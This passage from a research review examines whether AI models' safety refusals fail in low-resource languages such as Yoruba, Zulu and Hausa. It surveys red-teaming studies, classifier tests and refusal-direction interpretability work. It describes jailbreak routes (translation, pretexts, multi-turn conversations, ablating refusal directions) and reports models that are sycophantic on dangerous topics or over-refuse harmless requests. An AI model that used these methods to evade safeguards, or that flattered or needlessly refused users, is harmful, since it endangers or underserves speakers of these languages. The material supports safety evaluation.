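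The company's figures are simple differences in the rate of unsafe answers, so they are not comparable with Migone's conditional rates. The most affected models gave unsafe answers 20 to 25 percentage points more often in low-resource languages than in English. For other models, the difference was less than 6 points because they often gave unsafe answers in English too.

Welo Data also reports that the rates of unsafe answers were highest in two language families, Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo, which includes Zulu, Yoruba and Swahili. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in these families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. For example, if the rate were 30% in the Indo-European languages, it would be about 41% to 45% in the other two families. The true difference may be smaller, given Migone's warning about translation.

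The automated grader is another source of uncertainty. The company says its grader agreed closely with human experts, but such agreement is hard to ensure across 78 languages. The Singapore-led tests mentioned earlier used more than 6,000 requests in ten languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, automated grades in those tests differed materially from human grades in several languages. The largest differences were in Telugu and Japanese, even though Japanese has abundant digital text.

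### West African languages

Studies that cover only a few languages can use native speakers to write the requests or grade the answers, though not all do both. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) wrote 14 harmful requests in each of four Nigerian languages and sent them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of the matching English requests, compared with 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala has about 2 million speakers and very few language datasets.

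These differences are large, but the test doesn't show that language alone caused them. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages came with a pretext such as folklore or a historical drama. Faruna found that pretexts also made the model more compliant in English. A keyword program graded the answers by looking for English refusal phrases, so it would have counted a full-length refusal in Yoruba as compliance. With only 14 requests, each answer changes a language's rate by 7 percentage points.

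The published index of lost refusals also contains an error. Faruna defines it as

1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala this is 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the paper gives 0.55, which is 90% minus 35%. The scores for the other three languages have the same mistake. The mistake understates the loss as defined, so it does not undermine the claim of a gap, but the figures are best read as rough estimates.

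Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English, more than half of them about dangers specific to Nigeria, and translated them all into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They gave the requests to six models, and two native speakers per language graded a sample of the answers for harm and, separately, for whether the model had understood the request.

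| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Requests understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |

GPT-4o mini had the clearest safety gap between English and Yoruba. Its refusals fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its harmful answers more than doubled, rising 23 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood almost everything and was no less safe in Yoruba, where its harmful answers were 7 points lower. With about 120 answers per model in each language, chance could explain Gemini's drop but is very unlikely to explain GPT-4o mini's rise.

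The understanding scores matter because a model can give few harmful answers simply by failing to understand the requests. In Yoruba, Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests, the lowest rate in the table, but it understood just 8% of them. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of requests and gave harmful answers to 28%, more than twice its English rate. Testing only in Yoruba would have made the model look very safe for Nigerian users.

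The understanding scores are also flawed. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only 50% of the requests in English, fewer than in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. The graders may have counted some of its refusals as failures to understand. Llama 3.1 8B was scored as giving harmful answers to more Yoruba requests than it understood. The scores can distinguish 8% from 92%, but small differences between them mean little.

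The size of the gap also depends on the subject. Across all six models, attacks requesting harmful instructions succeeded 27% of the time in both English and Pidgin. In Pidgin, attacks involving cultural stereotypes and discrimination succeeded most often, at 44%. Many misuse tests concentrate on instructions, so they could miss the kind of harm these models handled worst in Pidgin.

### Newer models in ten African languages

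The models in those Nigerian tests are now old. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. An AI model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked that the scenarios were realistic, labelled the requests and reviewed the machine translations. Each tested model then answered the requests in the African languages and in English, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded 2,500 answers per model for safety and language quality.

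| Model | Safety score, African languages | Safety score, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The gap is about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, against 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. These are scores out of 100 for how well a model handled both harmful and harmless requests, not attack success rates. A garbled answer can lower the score without helping anyone do harm. Azime and colleagues found many such answers, in which the model did not properly refuse but its language was too poor to help, and call them "incidental non-assistance". The large gaps for the small models therefore reflect both weak safety and poor language ability.

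The good result for GPT-5.6 Luna is the strongest evidence that a recent commercial model can be nearly as safe in these languages as in English. However, the judge model is from the same company as Luna and may score Luna's style of answer too highly. The score is also an average over ten languages, so good results in nine of them could hide a serious problem in one, such as Wolof.

A model that can recognise harmful requests may still answer them unsafely. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which its developers had adapted to African languages, was the best open-weight model at classifying requests in those languages as safe or unsafe. It scored 90.6 out of 100 on that task but only 55.1 for the safety of its answers, compared with 77.4 for its answers in English.

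For many other languages, researchers have test requests but no results. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) collected 2,951 short harmful or sensitive requests, originally written in Albanian, on 11 subjects such as self-harm, health and radicalisation. The project did not test any models, so it offers no evidence for or against a gap in Albanian. Other researchers can ask for the dataset and use it.

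### Open-weight models in up to 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues, whose local rewriting was described earlier, also compared unsafe answers in English with the average over other languages. They used two sets of harmful requests, one in 60 languages and the other in 44.

| Model | Set 1, English | Set 1, other languages | Set 2, English | Set 2, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
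| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

On the first set, Olmo gave no unsafe answers in English but gave them to almost one request in seven in other languages, which an English-only test would have missed. Qwen3.5 27B showed almost no gap between English and other languages. Gemma was safer outside English on one set and less safe on the other, so the choice of requests can reverse the result.

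Llama 3.3 70B was most vulnerable in English on both sets, as were some of the commercial models discussed in the previous section. Anyanwu and colleagues found the opposite for the same model, with its rate of harmful answers rising from 16% in English to 31% in both Yoruba and Pidgin. The two studies used different requests and graders, which may explain part of the difference. Neuwinger and colleagues' averages also include languages with plenty of digital text, which is likely another reason, since a model can be safer outside English on average but less safe in Yoruba.

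### Agreeing with dangerous opinions

A model can also do harm by agreeing with a user who is wrong, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in 38 languages and on 33 topics, ranging from entertainment to illegal activities and drug use. They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters: Aya Expanse, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages.

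Small models often write poorly in these languages, so the researchers did not ask them to write anything. They gave each model a user's statement and two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that refused or disagreed, and calculated which reply the model considered more likely. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. The score for a reply of N tokens is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

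S = (1/N) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)]

Dividing by N prevents longer replies from scoring worse just because they have more tokens. The model counts as sycophantic on a statement if the agreeing reply has the higher score.

All six models agreed more often in the five least-resourced languages, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones. The increase ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M. In the worst cases, models agreed with statements on safety-critical topics more than 70% of the time. Two models were exceptions to this pattern in a middle group of languages, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Sarvam-M agreed slightly less often there than in high-resource languages, and Gemma 3 12B only 0.8 points more often. Both models have training aimed at languages in the middle group, but they still agreed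 more often in the least-resourced languages.

It is unclear how much of this is a safety failure. The increase for Qwen 2.5 7B was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that models offer no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages. But poor comprehension of the language would probably also produce similar increases on both kinds of topic. A model with no comprehension at all would have no basis for favoring disagreement and might choose the agreeing reply about half the time. Rates above 70% are harder to explain this way, unless the wording of the agreeing replies made the model more likely to choose them.

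The method also measures a preference between two prepared replies, and the model might write neither in a real conversation. Still, the result suggests a risk that refusal tests don't detect, because a person who asks a chatbot to confirm a dangerous belief has not made a harmful request.

### Harmless requests

People who speak these languages also lose out if models refuse harmless questions. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests for African languages, found that models often refused close to half of its harmless requests that contained unsafe-sounding words. Refusal rates did not clearly differ between English and the six African languages compared, but models gave incoherent or off-topic answers more often in the African languages. These answers affect the person asking in much the same way as a refusal, but fixing them requires better language ability, and loosening the safety rules would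 not help.

Safeguard classifiers can add further refusals. Azime and colleagues tested several open-weight classifiers on harmful and harmless requests in the ten African languages. Nearly half the classifiers scored 53 or less out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure that accounts for both kinds of error. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. Adding one of these classifiers to a product for Nigerian customers could therefore make the product less useful without making it safe. Commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds when asked to classify the same requests, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in these languages than in English.

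### The models that remain untested

Most of the evidence concerns models that are no longer among the most capable. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and four of Anyanwu and colleagues' six models were released in 2024. Welo Data describes its ten models only as "leading". It published its first results in December 2025, so if Migone's paper uses the same answers, none of the ten is a 2026 model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash are the most recent commercial models with results for answers in several low-resource languages, and both families include newer, stronger models.

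None of the studies above that name their models tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 gives a pooled safety score for only seven languages, all of which have far more digital text than low-resource languages. Azime and colleagues tested whether Claude models could classify requests, but did not grade Claude's answers.

Tests also cover these languages unevenly. Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu now appear in several studies, but commercial translation software doesn't support most of the 2,191 languages in Joshi and colleagues' class 0, so tests that rely on it can't include them. Models may handle these languages too poorly to help or harm anyone who uses them, but that could change as models improve.

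### What the first premise can bear

The first premise is true as stated, because at least some models are less safe in some low-resource languages. The safety gap is large for GPT-4 in Zulu and GPT-4o mini in Yoruba, and both models understood many of the requests. Olmo's average gap across non-English languages is also large, but many of those languages are better-resourced, so the average is weaker evidence about any one low-resource language.

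The gap is small for GPT-5.6 Luna, and absent or slightly reversed for Gemini 2.0 Flash in Yoruba and Pidgin. Llama 3.3 70B shows a reversed gap on average but a clear gap in the two Nigerian languages. Many of the other apparent reversals, such as Qwen3 32B in Yoruba, come from models that did not understand the requests, so they don't show that a better version of the same model would be safe.

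The premise is much weaker for today's frontier models. Given the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, it is reasonable to expect a small average gap on direct requests, at least in the better-known African languages. There is much less reason for confidence about innocent questions whose danger depends on local products, as in the Hausa case, or about languages that none of these studies covered. If the newest models still have serious failures in low-resource languages, they are most likely to be in these two areas.

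## Why refusals fail to carry over between languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Hausa for several reasons. Its developer may have had too little Hausa text for pretraining. Its safety training may have included few Hausa examples. A safeguard classifier trained mainly on English may have missed the request. Or the harm may be local and absent from English training sets. Each cause needs a different fix, and testers need different kinds of access to detect each one.

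### Little text or little safety data

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested whether refusals fail to carry over because low-resource languages have too little ordinary text or too few safety examples. They machine-translated one safety dataset into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu), so that every language had the same number of examples. They then used all of these examples to train a version of Llama 2 7B, Meta's open-weight model, that had no previous safety training. They also tested Meta's own safety-trained version.

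| Safety training | Harmful share of on-topic answers, high-resource | Harmful share of on-topic answers, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Translated example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was about equally unsafe in every language. The gap opened during that training, even though each language had the same amount of safety data. Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap originates in pretraining, because a model that has seen little Hausa text learns little from Hausa safety examples. Their reward model picked the safer of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no useful signal in the low-resource languages.

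Equal amounts of data may differ in quality, though. Translation software is probably worse in Kamba than in Spanish, and garbled examples teach a model less. The direct test of the pretraining explanation was also weak. Shen and colleagues repeated the training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The share of harmful responses fell by 2.4 percentage points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. Scarce text is still a plausible cause, but this experiment does not establish it.

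Later work suggests that safety data can help if training links it to what the model has already learned. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified the parts of two models that support safe answers. The models were safer in languages that shared more of these parts with high-resource languages, and disabling the shared parts reduced safety more in those languages. Training on translated safety examples, with most changes confined to the shared parts, reduced attack success more than the other methods tested. This suggests that safety in many languages depends on what the model learned from English or Chinese, and that some languages benefit from this much less than others.

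### Looking for refusal inside a model

Testing this idea means looking at a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces while processing a request. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

A request's score is how far its activations lie along this direction. Researchers can also remove the direction from the activations or add more of it. If the model stops refusing when they remove it and refuses more when they add it, the direction helps cause refusals.

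Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Removing a refusal direction learned from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in all the other languages. They therefore argued that models have one refusal mechanism for all the languages they handle safely. They attributed the remaining failures to the models' activations, which separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English.

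Yoruba does not fit that explanation well. In Llama 3.1 8B, a standard measure of separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), but the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study, so the study could not show whether others behave similarly. Two studies from 2026 examined more low-resource languages, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

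### Evidence that models register the harm

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended the same set of requests to 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Six had less than 0.1%: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Three open-weight models responded to 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, and GPT-4o mini classified which responses were refusals. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages and 44% in the six low-resource ones. The models differed considerably from one another, as their results in Dutch and Swahili show.

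| Model | Harmful requests refused, Dutch | Harmful requests refused, Swahili | Harmless requests refused, Dutch | Harmless requests refused, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3% | 22.9% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3% | 38.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Gemma refused harmful requests reliably in Swahili, so scarce Swahili text does not make failure inevitable for a model of this size. Qwen refused 44% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones in Yoruba, so most of its refusals there had little to do with whether the request was harmful.

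Aziz and colleagues then learned a direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored the low-resource requests along it. In most languages, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was true even in some cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower overall than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it. The researchers conclude that the models detect the harm but often fail to refuse.

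A further test used a gate, a small program that reads the activations, adds the direction when a request looks harmful and removes it when the request looks harmless. With its threshold set using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, the gate raised refusals of harmful requests from 44% to 67%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 10% to 13%. A shortage of safety examples can therefore be less of an obstacle than it looks, at least for models whose activations already contain the signal.

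The extra signal did not always produce a refusal. In Amharic, the gate flagged 84% of harmful requests to Qwen, but Qwen still failed to refuse 52% of all harmful requests after the gate added the direction. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals rather than harmful help, so some of those answers may have been useless. The three models scored between 23% and 35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the low-resource languages. Guessing would give 25%, so it is uncertain how well the models understood the requests.

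The harmless requests were also everyday instructions. A direction that separates them from requests about crime may partly detect the subject rather than the harm. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would have made a stricter test.

### Evidence that the connection to English is weak

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected the machine translations of the harmful requests, so the wording was probably better than in the requests that Aziz and colleagues used. The researchers calculated one direction from English and another from each African language, then measured how much of the English direction the other language retained:

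retained share = (English direction · other direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A share of 100% means translated harmful requests shift the activations as far along the English direction as English ones do. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative share means a shift the opposite way. The table gives results for translated requests at one middle layer in three of the models.

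| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%, at 27%. Its direction is about 59% as long as the English one, and the cosine between the two is 0.46, where 1 would mean they point exactly the same way. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.46 gives 27%. The researchers conclude that safety training in English mostly fails to carry over to these languages.

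This is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments by Aziz and colleagues, because the researchers measured activations without changing them. The models also split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the measurements for reasons unrelated to safety. The study also lacks a comparison with a language in which the models do refuse. The researchers say that no suitable language exists for models of this size, but Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with only about 10% of harmful requests in Polish and Thai. Either language could have shown how large the retained share is when refusals work.

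### Whether both accounts can be right

Aziz and colleagues tested whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones in the same language, while the other study measured how large that difference is compared with English. The difference can be small but still reliable. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 10 units on average in English but by only 1 in Hausa, a retained share of 10%. If the Hausa scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a random harmful request will still outscore a random harmless one 92% of the time. The scores would still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the difference would be too small to trigger a refusal mechanism designed for English.

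The directions may also combine recognising harm with refusing. *HARC* (2026) found that these correspond to separate directions inside a model, which diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In English, models usually refuse harmful requests, so subtracting the averages captures both. In Hausa, the same subtraction may capture only recognition, and the result would overlap little with the English direction. This is an inference from the three studies, but it fits what native speakers saw in the models' answers. Mistral, for example, complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, apparently having understood it.

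A faint signal can't explain the negative shares, however. For Swahili in Qwen2.5, the retained share was slightly below zero, which would normally mean that harmful requests score no higher than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests clearly scored higher. Both studies measured nearly the same layer of that model, so the results more likely differ because of the requests used, or because one study learned the direction from one language and the other from ten.

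Researchers who examine only one layer may miss a refusal signal that is present elsewhere in the network. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5 14B. At the layer that works best for English, the Bashkir refusal direction had almost nothing in common with the English one. The Bashkir direction was most similar 5 to 10 layers later, and the Tajik direction 5 to 10 layers earlier.

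Ivanova also found that repairing the signal only partly restored refusals in some languages. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. She checked the translations using her knowledge of related languages (Russian, Turkish and Farsi), so errors in the Bashkir requests may explain some of the difference.

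Both accounts can therefore be right about the general pattern, in which models often register the harm but connect it only weakly to refusal. The evidence that they register it is stronger for Swahili and Amharic, which both studies covered, than for Hausa and Twi, which Aziz and colleagues did not test. All these results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may differ. Nawal and colleagues examined cases in Lao and Haitian Creole where a model declined to fetch a harmful web page. At least 96.5% of the answers from larger and commercial models were real refusals, compared with 54% to 66% for the smallest models.

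### Harms with no English counterpart

Even a model that perfectly linked other languages to English would get no help from that link with dangers absent from its English training data. Aziz and colleagues tested their method on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Many concern local matters, such as regional separatism, religious tensions and supernatural claims. Without the method, Qwen refused 6% of the requests, Gemma 15% and Llama 16%. Gemma had refused 70% of the translated English requests in the six low-resource languages, so the local subjects probably account for much of its drop to 15%. But refusing is not always the best response to such requests, since a model can also correct a false claim.

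The gate missed only about 3% of the 1,316 requests about specifically Indonesian sensitivities, although it had learned mainly from translated English requests. This suggests that a model's ability to detect harm can extend to local subjects. However, the harmless requests in this test were again everyday instructions, so the result does not show that the gate could distinguish a harmful question about separatism from a school history question.

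Local wording seems to matter less than the language itself. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, rewriting a request with local references changed the retained share by at most about 3 percentage points. But those requests described harms that also exist in English. The toxic products in the Hausa study are a harder case because the model needs information about the product's danger, which neither more refusal training nor a stronger internal signal would supply.

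### Failures in the model and failures in the classifier

Many products combine a model with a safeguard classifier, and a user receives an unsafe answer only if both fail:

product failure rate = share of requests the model answers unsafely × share of those answers the classifier misses

Suppose the model answers 30% of harmful requests unsafely in Zulu and the classifier misses 10% of those answers. In Hausa, the model answers only 5% unsafely, but the classifier misses 60% of those answers. The product answers 3% of harmful requests unsafely in both languages. The developer should retrain the model for Zulu and the classifier for Hausa, but a tester who sees only the finished product can't tell the two cases apart.

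Researchers can tell whether the model or the classifier is failing by testing each separately. To test the model, they switch the classifier off and grade the answers. To test the classifier, they give it a fixed set of requests and answers labelled by speakers of the language, and count the harmful items it misses and the harmless ones it flags. They should also test the whole product, because an unusual spelling might get past both parts at once. Without separate tests, if the model refuses nearly everything harmful in Zulu, nobody will notice that the classifier does not work in Zulu until a jailbreak defeats the model.

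Researchers also use classifiers to grade models' answers, so a classifier's mistake can look like a model failure or hide one. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), human raters checked two classifiers' verdicts on the answers to 50 harmful requests per language. Qwen Guard agreed with the raters on every answer in Korean but only 70% in Swahili, while Gemma Guard agreed on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. The raters read the Swahili answers in Korean translation, so translation errors may account for some of the disagreement.

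### What language coverage claims mean

Meta's moderation tool Llama Guard covers eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), all with plenty of digital text. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for 17 languages, none of them low-resource. About 77% of its 1.91 million training examples are machine translations of an English dataset, with safety labels carried over from the originals. Raters checked 50 items per language and gave the translations an average of 81 out of 100, so translation worked reasonably well for these languages. This is little evidence that it would work for Hausa or Khmer, where translation software has less text to learn from.

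The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, claims that its classifier supports 119 languages and dialects. But 94% of the training data is in 13 languages, and Chinese and English alone make up nearly half. The other 106 share about 67,000 examples, an average of roughly 630 each. These are probably spread unevenly, because the team translated its material into only 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, the classifier must therefore rely on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in pretraining.

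*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared classifiers on a multilingual set of toxic prompts, using a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed harm and false alarms. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.5 in English and 83.6 in a pooled group of less common languages. WildGuard, trained on English data, fell from 93.9 to 37.5. A classifier's claim to cover many languages can therefore reflect a real advantage, though not in every language.

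*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that classifiers sometimes barely work even in languages with plenty of text. The researchers tested whether classifiers, run without a chat model, ranked subtle hate speech above harmless sentences that resembled it. A score of 0.5 is chance. The bottom row shows how accurately individual native speakers labelled the same sentences.

| Classifier | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
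|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

PolyGuard's 17 languages include Arabic and Hindi. A larger classifier helped a great deal in English but hardly at all in Arabic or romanised Hindi. The way people write may be part of the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* told its translation model to write Hindi only in the Devanagari script, so its translated Hindi examples leave out the Latin spelling that many people use in messages. The test is limited because developers designed these classifiers to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety detection systems.

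A developer's claim that a tool covers a language thus shows that the tool accepts text in that language and that the developer expects it to work there. Showing that it does work would require error rates for each language, measured on examples that native speakers wrote or checked. HaloGuard's developers took a step towards this by reserving up to 70% of their examples in the lowest-resource languages for testing, compared with 10% in high-resource ones. But those examples are also translations, so they miss local harms.

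### What each diagnosis requires

Finding an unsafe answer takes only a query and someone who can recognise the danger. Explaining the answer can take much more.

| Possible cause | How to test it | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not understand the request | Ask it to summarise the request in English | Queries |
| The harm is specific to a place | Compare local and general versions of the request in both languages | Queries and local knowledge |
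| The model complies with harmful requests | Switch the classifier off and grade the answers | The model without its classifier |
| The classifier misses harm | Give it labelled requests and answers | The classifier on its own |
| The model registers the harm but does not refuse | Measure and change its activations | The model's parameters |
| Pretraining or safety training had too little data | Train copies with more text or more safety examples | Parameters and computing power for training |

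Testers can get rough evidence of whether a model recognises harmful requests but fails to refuse them by asking it in one conversation whether a request is harmful, then sending the request itself in another. Azime and colleagues found that AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was much better at classifying requests in African languages than at answering them safely, which is consistent with this explanation. However, this method cannot locate the fault inside the network, and a classifier in front of the model may block the request before the model answers.

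Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to activations, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on closed commercial ones. But an outside tester does not always need that access, because the developer has the parameters and the classifier and can run the remaining tests once a Hausa speaker has supplied the requests that fail.

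## How known failures were discovered, and by whom

The best-known discovery counts against the second premise, that finding failures takes people who know the language and can query the model. Yong and colleagues at Brown University in the United States did not need a Zulu speaker to find that GPT-4 answered harmful requests in Zulu, because they used Google Translate.

Later tests relied much more on speakers of the languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces who designed, paid for and ran 12 African AI evaluation projects, and what each member contributed to three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held two contests for testers from across Asia, which it describes in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) and *Challenge Report* (2026).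 The table compares these and other tests by how the testers got access to the models and who handled the languages.

| Test | Who and where | Access to the models | Language work | Did the developer know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 12 languages, 2023 | Brown University, United States | Public version | Machine translation | Not known |
| Uhura, 2024 | Masakhane, a pan-African research community | Commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI | Human translators | Yes, several co-authors worked for OpenAI |
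| First Singapore contest, 2024 | IMDA, with institutes in nine Asian countries | Selected testers, with the companies' agreement | Speakers wrote the requests | Yes |
| Multilingual joint test, 2025 | Government institutes, led by Singapore | Open weights | Human and machine translation, with checks by speakers | Not known |
| Joint test of AI agents, 2025 (Kenya's part) | Kenya's AI Safety Institute | None of its own on record | Kenyan staff wrote and translated tasks | Not known |
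| Second Singapore contest, 2026 | IMDA, with institutes in 14 Asian countries | Invitation, using two open-weight models | Speakers wrote the attacks | Yes for one model, whose developer took part |
| Long conversations in African languages, 2026 | Stellenbosch University, South Africa | Public APIs | Machine translation, then speakers | Not known |
| Requests in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, 2026 | Researchers at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, Cameroon, and elsewhere | Commercial and open-weight models | Translation, with speakers as graders | Not known |

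Uhura is the only test in the table known to have used credits from a researcher access program. It measured truthfulness and knowledge of science in six African languages, not whether models refuse harmful requests. Adan and colleagues found that two more African projects, AfroBench and IrokoBench, used OpenAI credits, but both measure general ability. IrokoBench relied on support from five short-term sources. On this evidence, program credits have helped African researchers show that models perform worse in their languages, but there is no sign that the credits were used to find any of the refusal failures in the table.

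Access may still have been an obstacle in some cases. The table lists only published tests, so it omits tests that researchers could not afford to run and failures that nobody has found. It can show that a method was enough to find a particular failure, but it cannot rule out others.

### Long conversations in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski came closest to directly comparing translation software with speakers. They tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, using single harmful requests from the MultiJail set and conversations from a collection of 537 in which people had drawn harmful answers out of a model in English over several messages. They used Google Translate to translate both into Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu).

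To filter out bad translations, the researchers translated each item back into English and scored how well the result matched the original on three measures. They kept only the items that scored at least one standard deviation above the language's average on all three. This left 47 single requests and 55 conversations, so the study covers only the best machine translations.

Single requests mostly failed to get harmful answers. DeepSeek was the only model to answer more than 10% of them harmfully in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but chance could explain the differences between languages, and 47 requests are too few to rule out a modest gap.

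The conversations worked far better. The researchers first sent the translated messages in a fixed order. Then they gave native speakers the same goals and asked them to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves, for up to ten messages. Three people tested each language except Kiswahili, which had one tester.

| Language | Harmful, fixed translated messages | Harmful, human testers | Difference in points |
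|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
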